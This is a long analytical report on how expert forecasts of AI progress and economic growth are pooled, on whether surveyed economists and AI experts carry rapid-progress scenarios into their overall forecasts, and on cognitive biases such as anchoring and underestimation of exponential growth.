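Many public bodies publish scenarios without probabilities. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has described four such paths for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These include the stagnation option that Bouchard found missing from LEAP. Without probabilities, readers can't calculate an expected outcome from the OECD's paths, or from the Bank of England's three inflation scenarios of April 2026.

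Sarma and colleagues defend planning without agreed probabilities. They point out that defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without settling how likely it is. These planners choose contingencies that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, and work out responses. Sarma and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI and setting observable triggers for rethinking the plan, such as AI completing software projects that take weeks. They also warn against basing plans on futures that merely seem comfortable and probable.

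This approach prevents a forecaster from dismissing a tail scenario by giving it a 1% probability. But a government with a limited budget still has to decide which preparations to pay for. A precaution that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 5%, so the planner only needs to know whether the probability is above or below that threshold. When experts disagree, the answer can depend on the method used to combine their estimates.

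### Combining the forecasts of several people

Ten forecasters estimate the chance of a jump in AI capability. Eight say 2% and two say 40%. The mean is (8 × 2% + 2 × 40%) / 10 = 9.6%, and the median is 2%.

A third option is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 2% gives odds of about 0.02 and 40% gives odds of about 0.67. Multiplying the ten odds, taking the tenth root and converting back to a probability gives 3.9%. If the precaution above protects against this jump, it is worth buying only under the arithmetic mean, not under the other two rules.

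The rules also react differently when some of the forecasters change their minds.

| Pooling rule | Eight say 2%, two say 40% | Eight say 2%, two say 90% | Eight say 0.1%, two say 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 19.6% | 8.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.9% | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |

The median doesn't change when the two worried forecasters become nearly certain. This protects it from careless answers and misread questions, which the LEAP dispute showed to be a real danger. But if those two know something the others don't, the median leaves that information out. The mean gets 8 of its 9.6 percentage points from the same two people, so it reflects their view whether they are right or wrong. The geometric mean of odds falls between the median and the mean here, but it is sensitive to tiny probabilities, and a single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled figure zero.

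Another drawback of medians is that they may not add up to 100% across several scenarios. If three people each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, the median for each scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%. Murphy and colleagues report means for their scenario questions because means always add up to 100%. They report medians for most other questions.

When forecasters give whole distributions, there are two common ways to average them. One is to average the probabilities, which produces a mixture of the forecasters' distributions. The other is to average the percentiles, so the pooled 90th percentile is the average of the individual 90th percentiles.

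Averaging forecasters' percentiles can give a much thinner tail than averaging their probabilities. Suppose one forecaster expects time horizons to double three times over some period and another expects seven doublings, each with a bell curve whose standard deviation is one doubling. Averaging the percentiles gives a bell curve of the same width centered on five doublings, with about a 2% chance of more than seven. Averaging the probabilities gives two separate peaks and a 25% chance of more than seven. Both averages have a mean of five doublings, which each forecaster considers unlikely.

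The difference comes from the disagreement between forecasters. The variance of a mixture, which measures its spread, has two parts:

variance of the mixture = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

In the example, these parts are 1 and 4. Averaging the percentiles keeps the first and drops the second, as if the two people had agreed on the midpoint between their views.

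In LEAP's first three rounds, disagreement among experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts. For a question about the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the mixture of the experts' forecasts placed half of its probability between 7.3% and 34.6%. The experts' median 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. This narrower range shows how uncertain a typical expert was but omits much of the disagreement between experts.

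Murphy and colleagues caution that LEAP's mixtures may also be less reliable in the tails. For this question, panelists gave only their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so a panelist who saw a 10% chance of something extraordinary could not report it. Murphy and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Anything above a panelist's 75th percentile therefore comes from the shape of the fitted curve.

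The wording of questions can matter as much as the pooling rule. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, according to Sarma and colleagues. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, since earlier charts showed only the first. It also recommends showing the range of the middle half of individual forecasts, so that an average curve does not hide the disagreement.

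### Which way of combining is more accurate?

Taking the mean preserves a minority's warning, but research on accuracy often favors methods that produce less spread-out forecasts. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010) that averaging different, well-calibrated probability forecasts always produces a poorly calibrated one. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time.

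This happens because an average doesn't add up separate pieces of evidence. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each see a different clue that is right 80% of the time. If both clues point against the event, each forecaster correctly says 20%, and so the average is 20%. But someone who saw both clues would put the chance at 6%. Likewise, when both forecasters say 80%, the chance given both clues is 94%. The average is too close to 50% in both cases, so it is too high for an unlikely event.

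Some evidence also favors averaging percentiles. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that the average of percentiles, which the paper calls quantiles, has the same mean as the average of probabilities but is always narrower. In the paper's tests on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the percentile average scored better both where the probability average was too wide and where it was too narrow.

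*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes Ranjan and Gneiting's correction, which passes the averaged probability through a curve with two adjustable parameters, alpha and beta. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan extended the method from single events to whole distributions. If both parameters are 1, the average stays the same. If both are 2, a probability p becomes 3p² − 2p³, which moves low probabilities down and high ones up. The ten forecasters' mean of 9.6% would then become 2.6%, close to the median. If this much correction is right, a low pooled figure can be the better forecast even when some forecasters are worried.

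The right correction depends on past results. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that the correction can produce calibrated forecasts from calibrated inputs, but that its parameters must be estimated from training data. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with what happened. Nobody has a comparable record for jumps in AI capability, so the choice of 2 above is only an illustration.

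The case for a narrower average is also weaker when the forecasters share the same evidence. If ten AI experts have read the same benchmark results, their forecasts are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If they disagree about what the results mean, the spread of their answers is part of the uncertainty, and averaging their probabilities into a mixture keeps that spread. A mixture can also help when individual forecasters are too confident, because it widens their ranges. Murphy and colleagues use a mixture to show the full range of expert belief, but acknowledge that it may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts.

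The survey results of Lichtendahl and colleagues show which average scores better across the whole range of growth and inflation, where most outcomes fall near the middle, so they don't settle which is better for extreme events. Telling a true probability of 2% from one of 9.6% takes many comparable cases. Over twenty independent questions, the chance that no extreme event happens is about 67% if the true probability is 2% each time, and still about 13% if it is 9.6%.

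## Do forecasters carry their tail scenario into their overall forecast?

Economists and superforecasters mostly carry their tail scenario into their overall forecast, judging by the growth forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected. AI experts' overall forecasts are about 0.3 percentage points lower than their own scenarios imply for 2030, and about 0.7 points lower for 2050. But these comparisons use group figures, which can show a gap that large even if every individual is perfectly consistent. The mild effects that respondents expected from rapid AI progress matter more, because they would keep the overall forecast near the baseline even if respondents fully carried the tail scenario into it.

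### What the survey asked

The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour, so the answers probably reflect more thought than most surveys get. But Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom only 147 finished and 121 met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and region.

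Respondents gave a probability for each of the three AI scenarios and then forecast growth and other economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050. They gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth overall and under rapid progress, but only a median under slow and moderate progress.

The scenarios describe AI capabilities, but respondents forecast economic outcomes. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay the use of those capabilities. A forecaster can therefore take rapid AI progress seriously and still expect ordinary economic growth.

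The dates also help explain why growth forecasts for both 2030 and 2050 could reasonably differ only modestly between scenarios. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the 2030 growth question covers the five years from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. If AI reached the rapid scenario's level only in late 2030, the growth that followed would come after that period. The 2050 question covers 2045 to 2049, by which time a world where progress was slow up to 2030 may have caught up.

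### Implied and stated growth forecasts

Karger and colleagues do not publish an implied forecast for each group, but their results contain the numbers needed to calculate one. For economists, the average probabilities are 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 in those scenarios are 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The implied forecast is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47%.

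The economists' stated overall median is 2.5%. The same calculation for the other groups and for 2050 gives these results.

| Group | Implied, 2030 | Stated, 2030 | Implied, 2050 | Stated, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.47% | 2.5% | 2.59% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.56% | 2.5% | 2.60% | 2.5% |
| General public | 2.56% | 2.4% | 2.94% | 3.0% |
| AI experts | 2.85% | 2.5% | 3.68% | 3.0% |

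The gaps for economists and superforecasters are small enough that rounding could produce them, since many people answer in halves of a percentage point. The AI experts' gaps are larger, and the difference between means and medians explains little of them. If growth in each scenario follows a roughly bell-shaped curve, the median of the AI experts' mixture would be about 2.8% for 2030 and 3.6% for 2050, still well above the forecasts they stated.

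Sampling error could explain more of the difference, because the analysis kept growth forecasts from only 47 AI experts. The 95% confidence interval for their median overall forecast is 2.4% to 3.0% for 2030 and 2.5% to 4.5% for 2050, and each implied forecast falls within the interval for its year.

Combining averages and medians from different people can also create a gap even when no individual has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters each expect 2% growth if there is no rapid progress.

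| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 4% | 2.1% |
| B | 5% | 8% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 8% | 5.0% |
| Group figure | 20% (mean) | 8% (median) | 2.3% (median) |

In this invented group, each forecaster's overall figure is exactly the weighted average of their scenarios. But weighting the group figures the same way gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2%, 0.9 points above the group's median overall figure. The AI experts resemble this group because a minority of them expect far more growth than the rest. The middle half of their growth forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress runs from 3.1% to 10.0%, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for the economists.

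Comparing each person's stated forecast with their implied one would avoid the problem. Karger and colleagues made this comparison to check the data but have not published the size of the individual gaps.

### Outcomes other than growth

Some of the survey's other outcomes should respond to AI capability more directly than growth does. The same calculation gives mixed results for the economists' other forecasts.

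| Outcome | Implied, 2030 | Stated, 2030 | Implied, 2050 | Stated, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in labor productivity | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation | 60.8% | 61.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 73.1% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 12.6% | 10.1% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| Share of US electricity used by AI | 4.2% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

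The forecasts of labor productivity, the value produced per hour of work, show the clearest sign that forecasters carry little of their tail scenario into their overall forecast. The economists' overall median for growth in 2030 is 2.0%, the same as their median under slow progress and close to the recent rate of 1.94%. Yet they gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, and expected growth of 2.5% and 3.2% respectively in those scenarios. This evidence is only suggestive, because the confidence interval for the overall median extends from 2.0% to 2.5%.

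The overall 2030 forecast for AI-assisted work hours is also below the weighted average of the scenario forecasts. But the overall median should be below that average, because the scenario forecasts have a long upper tail, ranging from 8% of hours under slow progress to 24.2% under rapid progress. For 2050, the overall forecast nearly matches the weighted average.

### Is there enough probability in the upper tail?

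The AI experts' overall 90th percentile for growth in 2050 is 5.3%, which implies a 10% chance of faster growth. But 5.3% is also their median under rapid progress, a scenario they give a 16% chance. Rapid progress therefore accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points, leaving only 2 for slow and moderate progress, which together have a probability of 84%.

On these figures, growth has only about a 2% chance of exceeding 5.3% if AI progress is slow or moderate. That is hard to reconcile with the AI experts' other answers. Their median growth forecast under moderate progress is 4.0%, and a quarter of them forecast 6.0% or higher.

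A rough reconstruction shows how large the mismatch is. It uses bell curves of the same width for growth under slow and moderate progress, with the width chosen to reproduce the group's overall 10th percentile. It then adds the rapid scenario, using the percentiles respondents gave for it. This gives an estimate of the chance that growth exceeds the group's stated 90th percentile. That chance would be 10% in a fully consistent forecast.

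| Group | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 9% |
| Superforecasters | 12% | 5% |
| General public | 15% | 10% |
| AI experts | 13% | 20% |

The economists' forecasts pass the consistency check for both dates. The superforecasters gave the upper tail for 2050 about twice the weight that their scenarios imply. Only the AI experts' 2050 forecast substantially underweights the tail, with about half the probability above 5.3% that their scenarios imply. On the same assumptions, a 90th percentile consistent with those scenarios would be about 6.3%.

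Like the implied forecasts, this reconstruction is weakened by combining answers from different people, and it also depends on the shape of the curves. A quarter of the AI experts do have heavy tails, putting their overall 90th percentile for 2050 at 10% growth or more, but the group's median 90th percentile does not reflect their forecasts.

### What the coherence checks could catch

Two of the checks that led Karger and colleagues to email respondents and invite revisions bear directly on carry-over.

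One check compared each respondent's stated overall forecast with the implied one. According to the published formula, it flagged an answer only if the gap was more than five times the stated forecast. If someone stated 2.5%, the implied forecast would have to be above 15% or below −10%. The check would flag a respondent with the economists' average probabilities, and their usual forecasts for slow and moderate progress, only if that respondent expected growth of more than 90% a year under rapid progress. The factor of five may be a misprint for something stricter, but as published the check would miss any ordinary failure to carry the tail scenario into the overall forecast.

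The other check flagged any overall forecast outside the range of the respondent's three conditional forecasts. Only this check led to exclusion, and only if the respondent did not fix the problem. For growth in 2030, the published results leave out 3 of the 69 economists, 5 of the 52 AI experts, 3 of the 38 superforecasters and 106 of the 401 members of the public.

About a quarter of the public therefore broke even this lenient rule and did not correct their answers. The experts did much better. But someone can ignore the tail and still give an overall forecast just inside the range. A person who expects 2%, 3% and 10% growth in the three scenarios would pass with an overall forecast of 2.1%, whatever probabilities they gave the scenarios.

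Because of the revisions and exclusions, the published data can't show how people answer when nobody checks their work. The process slightly lowered the median growth forecasts for 2030 under rapid progress, from 3.5% to 3.3% among economists and from 4.0% to 3.7% among AI experts. The economists' overall median stayed at 2.5%.

Some of the other checks could also have led to fewer extreme forecasts. One flagged growth forecasts above 30% a year, and another flagged people who disagreed with more than 85% of the sample about the direction of AI's effect on an outcome. The emails said respondents should keep any answer that reflected their true beliefs, but a person with an unusual forecast may still take a query as a hint to moderate it.

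### Contradictions in the spread of outcomes

A further test uses the width of the forecasts. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's percentiles, once for the overall forecast and once for rapid progress. They then worked out what the respondent must believe about the remaining cases, slow and moderate progress combined. If p is the probability of rapid progress, the earlier rule for the variance of a mixture becomes

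overall variance = p × variance under rapid progress + (1 − p) × variance otherwise + p × (1 − p) × (difference between the two means)².

Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects growth of 5.5% in that case, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their overall forecast is 3%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The mean without rapid progress must then be about 1.9%. The spread within the rapid scenario contributes 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the overall variance, and the difference between the means contributes 0.3 × 0.7 × 3.6² = 2.7. These add up to 3.9, but the stated overall variance is 1.5² = 2.25. The variance under slow or moderate progress would have to be negative, which is impossible. Either the overall range is too narrow or the probability of rapid progress is too high.

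The paper gives two different ranges for the share of economists whose distributions were incoherent. The range is 11% to 21% in the text, depending on the question and year, but 5.7% to 15.6% in the detailed results. Both appear in the March 2026 version, so a later revision does not explain the mismatch. The detailed results are the better guide because they list every question separately. In those results, the share of economists for the growth question was 7.0% for 2030 and 15.6% for 2050. The 2030 shares were higher in the other groups, at 17.4% of superforecasters, 22.2% of AI experts and 37.9% of the public.

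Some of these contradictions may come from the curve fitting rather than from the respondents, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. For growth, they fitted a normal distribution, which is symmetrical and has thin tails. A forecaster might see a 95% chance of growth around 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a 5% chance of growth around 15%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correct 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the overall forecast are then roughly 0.8%, 2.1% and 3.6%. A normal curve fitted to those percentiles has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, while the forecast's actual standard deviation is about 3.1, because the possible boom lies beyond the 90th percentile. This forecaster would be judged incoherent even though every answer is correct.

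The researchers removed incoherent distributions before analyzing the spread of opinion. Some of these distributions may have come from people who neglected the tail, and others from people whose tail was too heavy for three percentiles to describe. The share of people who failed to carry the tail into their overall forecast could therefore be higher or lower than the share of incoherent distributions.

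### The February 2026 replication

LEAP, the monthly panel described earlier, ran a shorter version of the survey with 231 experts (54 economists, 126 AI experts and 51 computer scientists) from February 9 to March 2, 2026. They considered rapid progress more likely than the original respondents did. The economists' median probability was 20%, compared with 10% in the original survey. Overall growth forecasts hardly differed between the two surveys, and the economists' median for 2030 was 2.5% in both.

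The LEAP results give median scenario probabilities rather than means, and the medians add up to slightly less than 100%. Scaling them up to total 100% gives these approximate implied forecasts.

| LEAP group | Implied, 2030 | Stated, 2030 | Implied, 2050 | Stated, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| AI experts | 3.1% | 2.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Computer scientists | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
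| Superforecasters | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| General public | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

The stated forecast is lower than the implied one in all ten comparisons. Median probabilities don't seem to explain the gap, because the same method gives the original economists an implied forecast of 2.4% for 2030, slightly below their stated one. LEAP also appears to have kept all of its experts' growth forecasts, so its data may include inconsistent answers that the original survey would have corrected or excluded.

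The AI experts' result for 2030 is the most striking. Their median probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress were 20%, 55% and 23%, and their median growth forecasts were 2.3%, 3.0% and 4.0% respectively. An overall median near 3% would fit these answers, but theirs was 2.5%, closer to their forecast for slow progress than to the one for moderate progress, which they considered most likely. Differences among respondents could explain some of the gap, as in the three-person example, but LEAP provides better evidence of weak carry-over than the original survey does.

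The unchanged overall median is weaker evidence than it looks, because the economists expected little growth even under rapid progress. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow or moderate progress to rapid progress should raise their mean forecast by only about 0.1 points.

LEAP economists put their 90th percentile for 2030 at 5.0%, compared with 4.0% in the original survey. They may have seen a greater chance of rapid progress and reflected it in their upper tail rather than their median. But their 10th percentile was lower, at 0.6% instead of 1.0%, so they may just have been less certain overall. The two surveys questioned different people in different ways, so comparing them can't show how any individual's forecast changed.

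### Why the scenario makes so little difference

Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty about growth comes from uncertainty about AI progress. They divided the total variance in the forecasts into four parts. The shares for the economists' 2030 growth forecasts were as follows.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
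| Disagreement between forecasters about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The scenarios account for about 5% of the variance. Most of that share reflects individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and only a small part reflects disagreement about AI capabilities. The result attracted attention when Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quoted a summary that put the share at 5.2% and wrongly attributed it to disagreement.

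The share is low because economists' growth forecasts differ little between scenarios. They expect 3.3% growth under rapid progress and an average of about 2.3% otherwise, so the difference between scenarios contributes about 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97² = 0.11 to a total variance of 2.23, or 5%. If they had expected 10% growth under rapid progress, with the same probabilities and spread within scenarios, the share would have been about 77%.

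The method could have produced a different result. Karger and colleagues illustrate it with two invented forecasters. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. In that example, the scenarios account for 89% of the variance.

The real respondents disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mostly about how capable AI will become. The contradiction is weaker if respondents imagined different levels of AI under the same label, "rapid", because the calculation would then count a disagreement about capability as one about economics. The researchers think this effect is small, because the written explanations suggest that respondents interpreted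 the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

The overall forecast depends much more on the size of the conditional forecasts than on any failure to carry them over. With the economists' scenario probabilities, raising growth under rapid progress from 3.3% to 10% would lift the implied forecast for 2030 from 2.47% to 3.4%. Raising it to 30%, a rate discussed in some of the literature, would lift the implied forecast to 6.2%. By comparison, the gaps between implied and stated forecasts are mostly a few tenths of a percentage point.

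### How mild should the effects of rapid progress be?

Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow diffusion. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise measured productivity because businesses had to reorganize around them. Some economists expected energy, chips and data center construction to limit how quickly AI could spread. Others pointed to aging populations, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change, which could offset part of the gain.

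Some of the explanations were that rapid progress could lead to extreme outcomes that would reduce growth, such as war, social unrest, a loss of control over AI or a large exit from the workforce. A forecaster who takes these possibilities seriously may have a wide range and a modest median. The economists' median range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 1.0% to 7.0%, so a median of 3.5% doesn't mean they ignored extreme outcomes.

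The baseline also affects how cautious the forecasts look. The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% is close to the recent average but higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison. Those eight range from 1.9% to 2.1%, about the same as the economists' 2.0% forecast for slow progress. Relative to those eight forecasts, the economists expect AI and other factors to add about half a percentage point a year, which is also what their scenarios imply.

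Published estimates of AI's economic effects vary far more than the survey medians do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the views of two economists. Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. Acemoglu's estimate covers the tasks that businesses can realistically hand to AI in the near term, and Korinek's highest figure assumes AI that can do most human work. The two estimates don't conflict, so a forecaster could accept both and give each a probability.

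Asking everyone about the same scenarios removes some of that ambiguity, but the survey's forecasts still differ widely. The median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress is 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. Economists skeptical of high growth note that no developed economy has sustained double-digit rates. Those who expect much faster growth reply that none of those economies had AI that could replace most workers and automate research. Past growth rates can't settle this dispute, because they come from economies in which the supply of human labor limited production.

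Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part, thinks the consensus is far too low. According to the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress a 49% chance in LEAP's February survey and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. Bayesian Investor argues that many of the survey's forecasts will probably prove too cautious by a factor of about ten.

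The post's main objection is to treating capability and diffusion as separate. Past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them and existing companies had to change. Sufficiently capable AI could start new companies and do most of the work in them, so greater capability would itself speed up diffusion. The author also suspects that some respondents imagined rapid progress until 2030 followed by a halt, which would let them avoid making unusual forecasts for later decades.

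An economist quoted in the post gives a different reason for a low 2050 figure. If AI spreads through the economy between 2040 and 2045, the boom could be over before the five years in the question begin. Bayesian Investor doubts that growth would then return to normal, because AI workers would keep removing the limit that population places on production. They disagree about economics, and a forecaster who holds either view can have consistent numbers.

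The post also raises the possibility of selection bias. Thirty of the roughly 2,200 AI industry professionals on the researchers' list completed the survey, and those who expect AI to change everything soon may have been too busy to spend eight hours on it. That is plausible but untested, and people with little interest in AI's economic effects had a reason to decline too. The post's author is also an outlier, with the highest probability of rapid progress of any superforecaster in the survey.

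### Could anchoring explain the forecasts?

Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have anchored too heavily on historical data. The survey prominently displayed a chart of past values beside each forecasting question. Bayesian Investor independently gives anchoring on familiar historical rates as one explanation for the low forecasts.

The coherence tests would miss much of this effect. Suppose a respondent would forecast 2%, 4% and 12% in the three scenarios without the chart, and the chart pulls each answer halfway toward 2.4%, to 2.2%, 3.2% and 7.2%. The overall forecast also moves halfway toward 2.4%, so it still equals the weighted average. The respondent would pass every check but still underweight the tail, because the outcomes they imagined would be too mild.

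Anchoring could also have raised some answers. The survey told respondents that LEAP experts had, on average, expected 22.3% of a future panel to choose the rapid scenario. The economists still gave rapid progress only a 14% probability, and they might have given it less if they hadn't seen the LEAP figure.

Everyone saw the same kind of chart, so the survey can't separate anchoring on it from a reasoned belief that growth changes slowly. Showing the chart to a random half of the respondents would test for anchoring. If those who didn't see it gave higher forecasts under rapid progress but the same scenario probabilities, the chart would be lowering forecasts for that scenario.

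### The missing test for AI capability

None of these results directly tests forecasts of AI capability. A low growth forecast could come from a respondent's judgment about how capable AI would become, how quickly businesses would adopt it or how the economy would respond. AI-assisted work hours and electricity use depend more directly on capability, but also on adoption, prices and construction.

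Karger and colleagues asked two questions about capability itself, one about a household robot that can do most chores and one about AI systems that reliably carry out requests. But they asked only for overall probabilities, not for probabilities under each scenario, so nobody can check whether forecasters carried their tail scenario into their overall forecast. No published survey appears to have made the full comparison for a capability benchmark. That would require each person's scenario probabilities, their forecast of a measure such as the time horizon under each scenario, and their overall forecast of the same measure. Time horizons could differ between scenarios by a factor of ten or more, so a failure to carry the tail over would be much easier to see than in growth forecasts that differ by a percentage point.

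## What in human judgment pulls forecasts toward the baseline, and what pushes them away?

People who extend a trend or give a range tend to stay too close to a central value, while people who judge the probability of a described event tend to overestimate it. Scenario-based surveys involve both kinds of judgment, so they could produce both errors. Psychologists found most of these effects in students and volunteers, usually with questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Later studies found several of them among economists, doctors and other experts. None of the experiments below involved forecasts of AI or any other technology, so applying their results to AI is an inference.

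### Anchoring on a starting number

Anchoring works even when the starting number is obviously irrelevant. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100 in front of participants. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. The 55-point difference on the wheel moved the median estimate by 20 points, or 36% of the distance. Payments for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

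People also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320. The median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, so their first few steps gave a smaller result, and their median answer was 512.

Anchoring has replicated well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) retested 13 psychological findings with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the strongest. Anchoring also affects experts. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (Northcraft and Neale, 1987), real estate agents who had been given different listing prices visited a house and estimated its value. Kahneman later calculated that the agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference between the listing prices, compared with 48% for business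 students.

If AI forecasters start from the recent trend, anchoring should make them adjust too little for rapid progress, both within the rapid scenario and in the overall forecast. But a forecaster who starts from a vivid account of runaway AI progress would stay too close to that account. Unlike a number on a wheel, the recent trend contains real information, so a good forecast may belong near it.

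Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professional forecasters revise their economic forecasts too much on the whole, although they underreact to some public news. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, attribute the problem to forecasters trusting their private information too much. An AI researcher who has seen an impressive unreleased model might therefore overreact to it.

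### Underestimating exponential growth

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor each period. This error resembles anchoring on an early step of a calculation. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend a rising index of air pollution. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

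*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) uses the example of a pollution index that goes 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 in successive years. The best prediction for five years later is 22,026. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) gives a simple model of the typical error. If the true growth factor per period is e^b, people behave as if it were about e^(βb), where β is typically below 0.2. The index grows by a factor of 2.72 a year, so b is 1. Someone with a β of 0.2 would act as if it grew by a factor of 1.22 and predict about 400. The 1978 paper also found that giving people more data points didn't improve their predictions.

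The bias also affected how people saw events they were living through. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked participants in March 2020 how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7%.

For AI, this bias would make the rapid scenario too mild. Suppose time horizons double four times under moderate progress and eight times under rapid progress, growing by factors of 16 and 256. A forecaster who perceives only half of the doublings will expect factors of 4 and 16, so the ratio between the two scenarios shrinks from 16 to 4. A coherence check would not detect this error or anchored conditional forecasts.

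The bias should be weaker among people who already think in doublings. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested 122 people during the pandemic and found the largest underestimates on charts with linear scales and better predictions on logarithmic ones. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants underestimated growth on a linear scale but overestimated it on a logarithmic one. AI researchers usually plot time horizons on logarithmic scales, so they may underestimate growth less, or even overestimate it. The bias also can't directly explain the low growth forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, because they asked for an annual rate, and answering "30%" requires no compounding.

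Growth is even harder to judge when its pace is uncertain. In *Hidden skewness*, Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016) asked students in London about an asset that starts at 100 and, in each of 140 periods, either rises by 21.2% or falls by 18.9% with equal probability. The median final value is about 30, and the 90th percentile is about 746. In each of five rounds, at least 79% of the 29 students overestimated the median and at least 72% underestimated the 90th percentile, even though they had calculators and saw a sample result after each round. The errors were much smaller when the asset ran for only 14 periods. The students apparently missed how repeated multiplication stretches the upper tail.

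AI capability seldom declines, so another of the experiments matches it more closely. In that experiment, an asset rose by either 80% or 10% in each of 12 periods. The most likely final value was about 6,025, and 89% of participants underestimated it. Strong growth can therefore lead to a low central forecast, and large uncertainty about growth can leave the upper tail too thin even if the central forecast is high.

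### Expecting trends to flatten

Forecasters who see a rising line often predict values below its continuation. Psychologists call this trend damping, and many once explained it as anchoring on the last data point. Harvey and Reimers (2013) showed in *Trend Damping* that this explanation is inadequate. In one of their three experiments, 243 people viewed charts of sales figures scattered around straight lines and predicted the next eight points.

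| Actual slope (pixels per period) | Average predicted slope, little noise | Average predicted slope, more noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| 5.4 | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People flattened the steep lines but made the shallow ones steeper. Adjusting too little from the last point would alone have flattened every line. Their answers also depended on the other charts they saw. For the same noisy line with a slope of 3.0, people predicted 2.78 on average when the other lines they saw were shallower, and 3.51 when the others were steeper.

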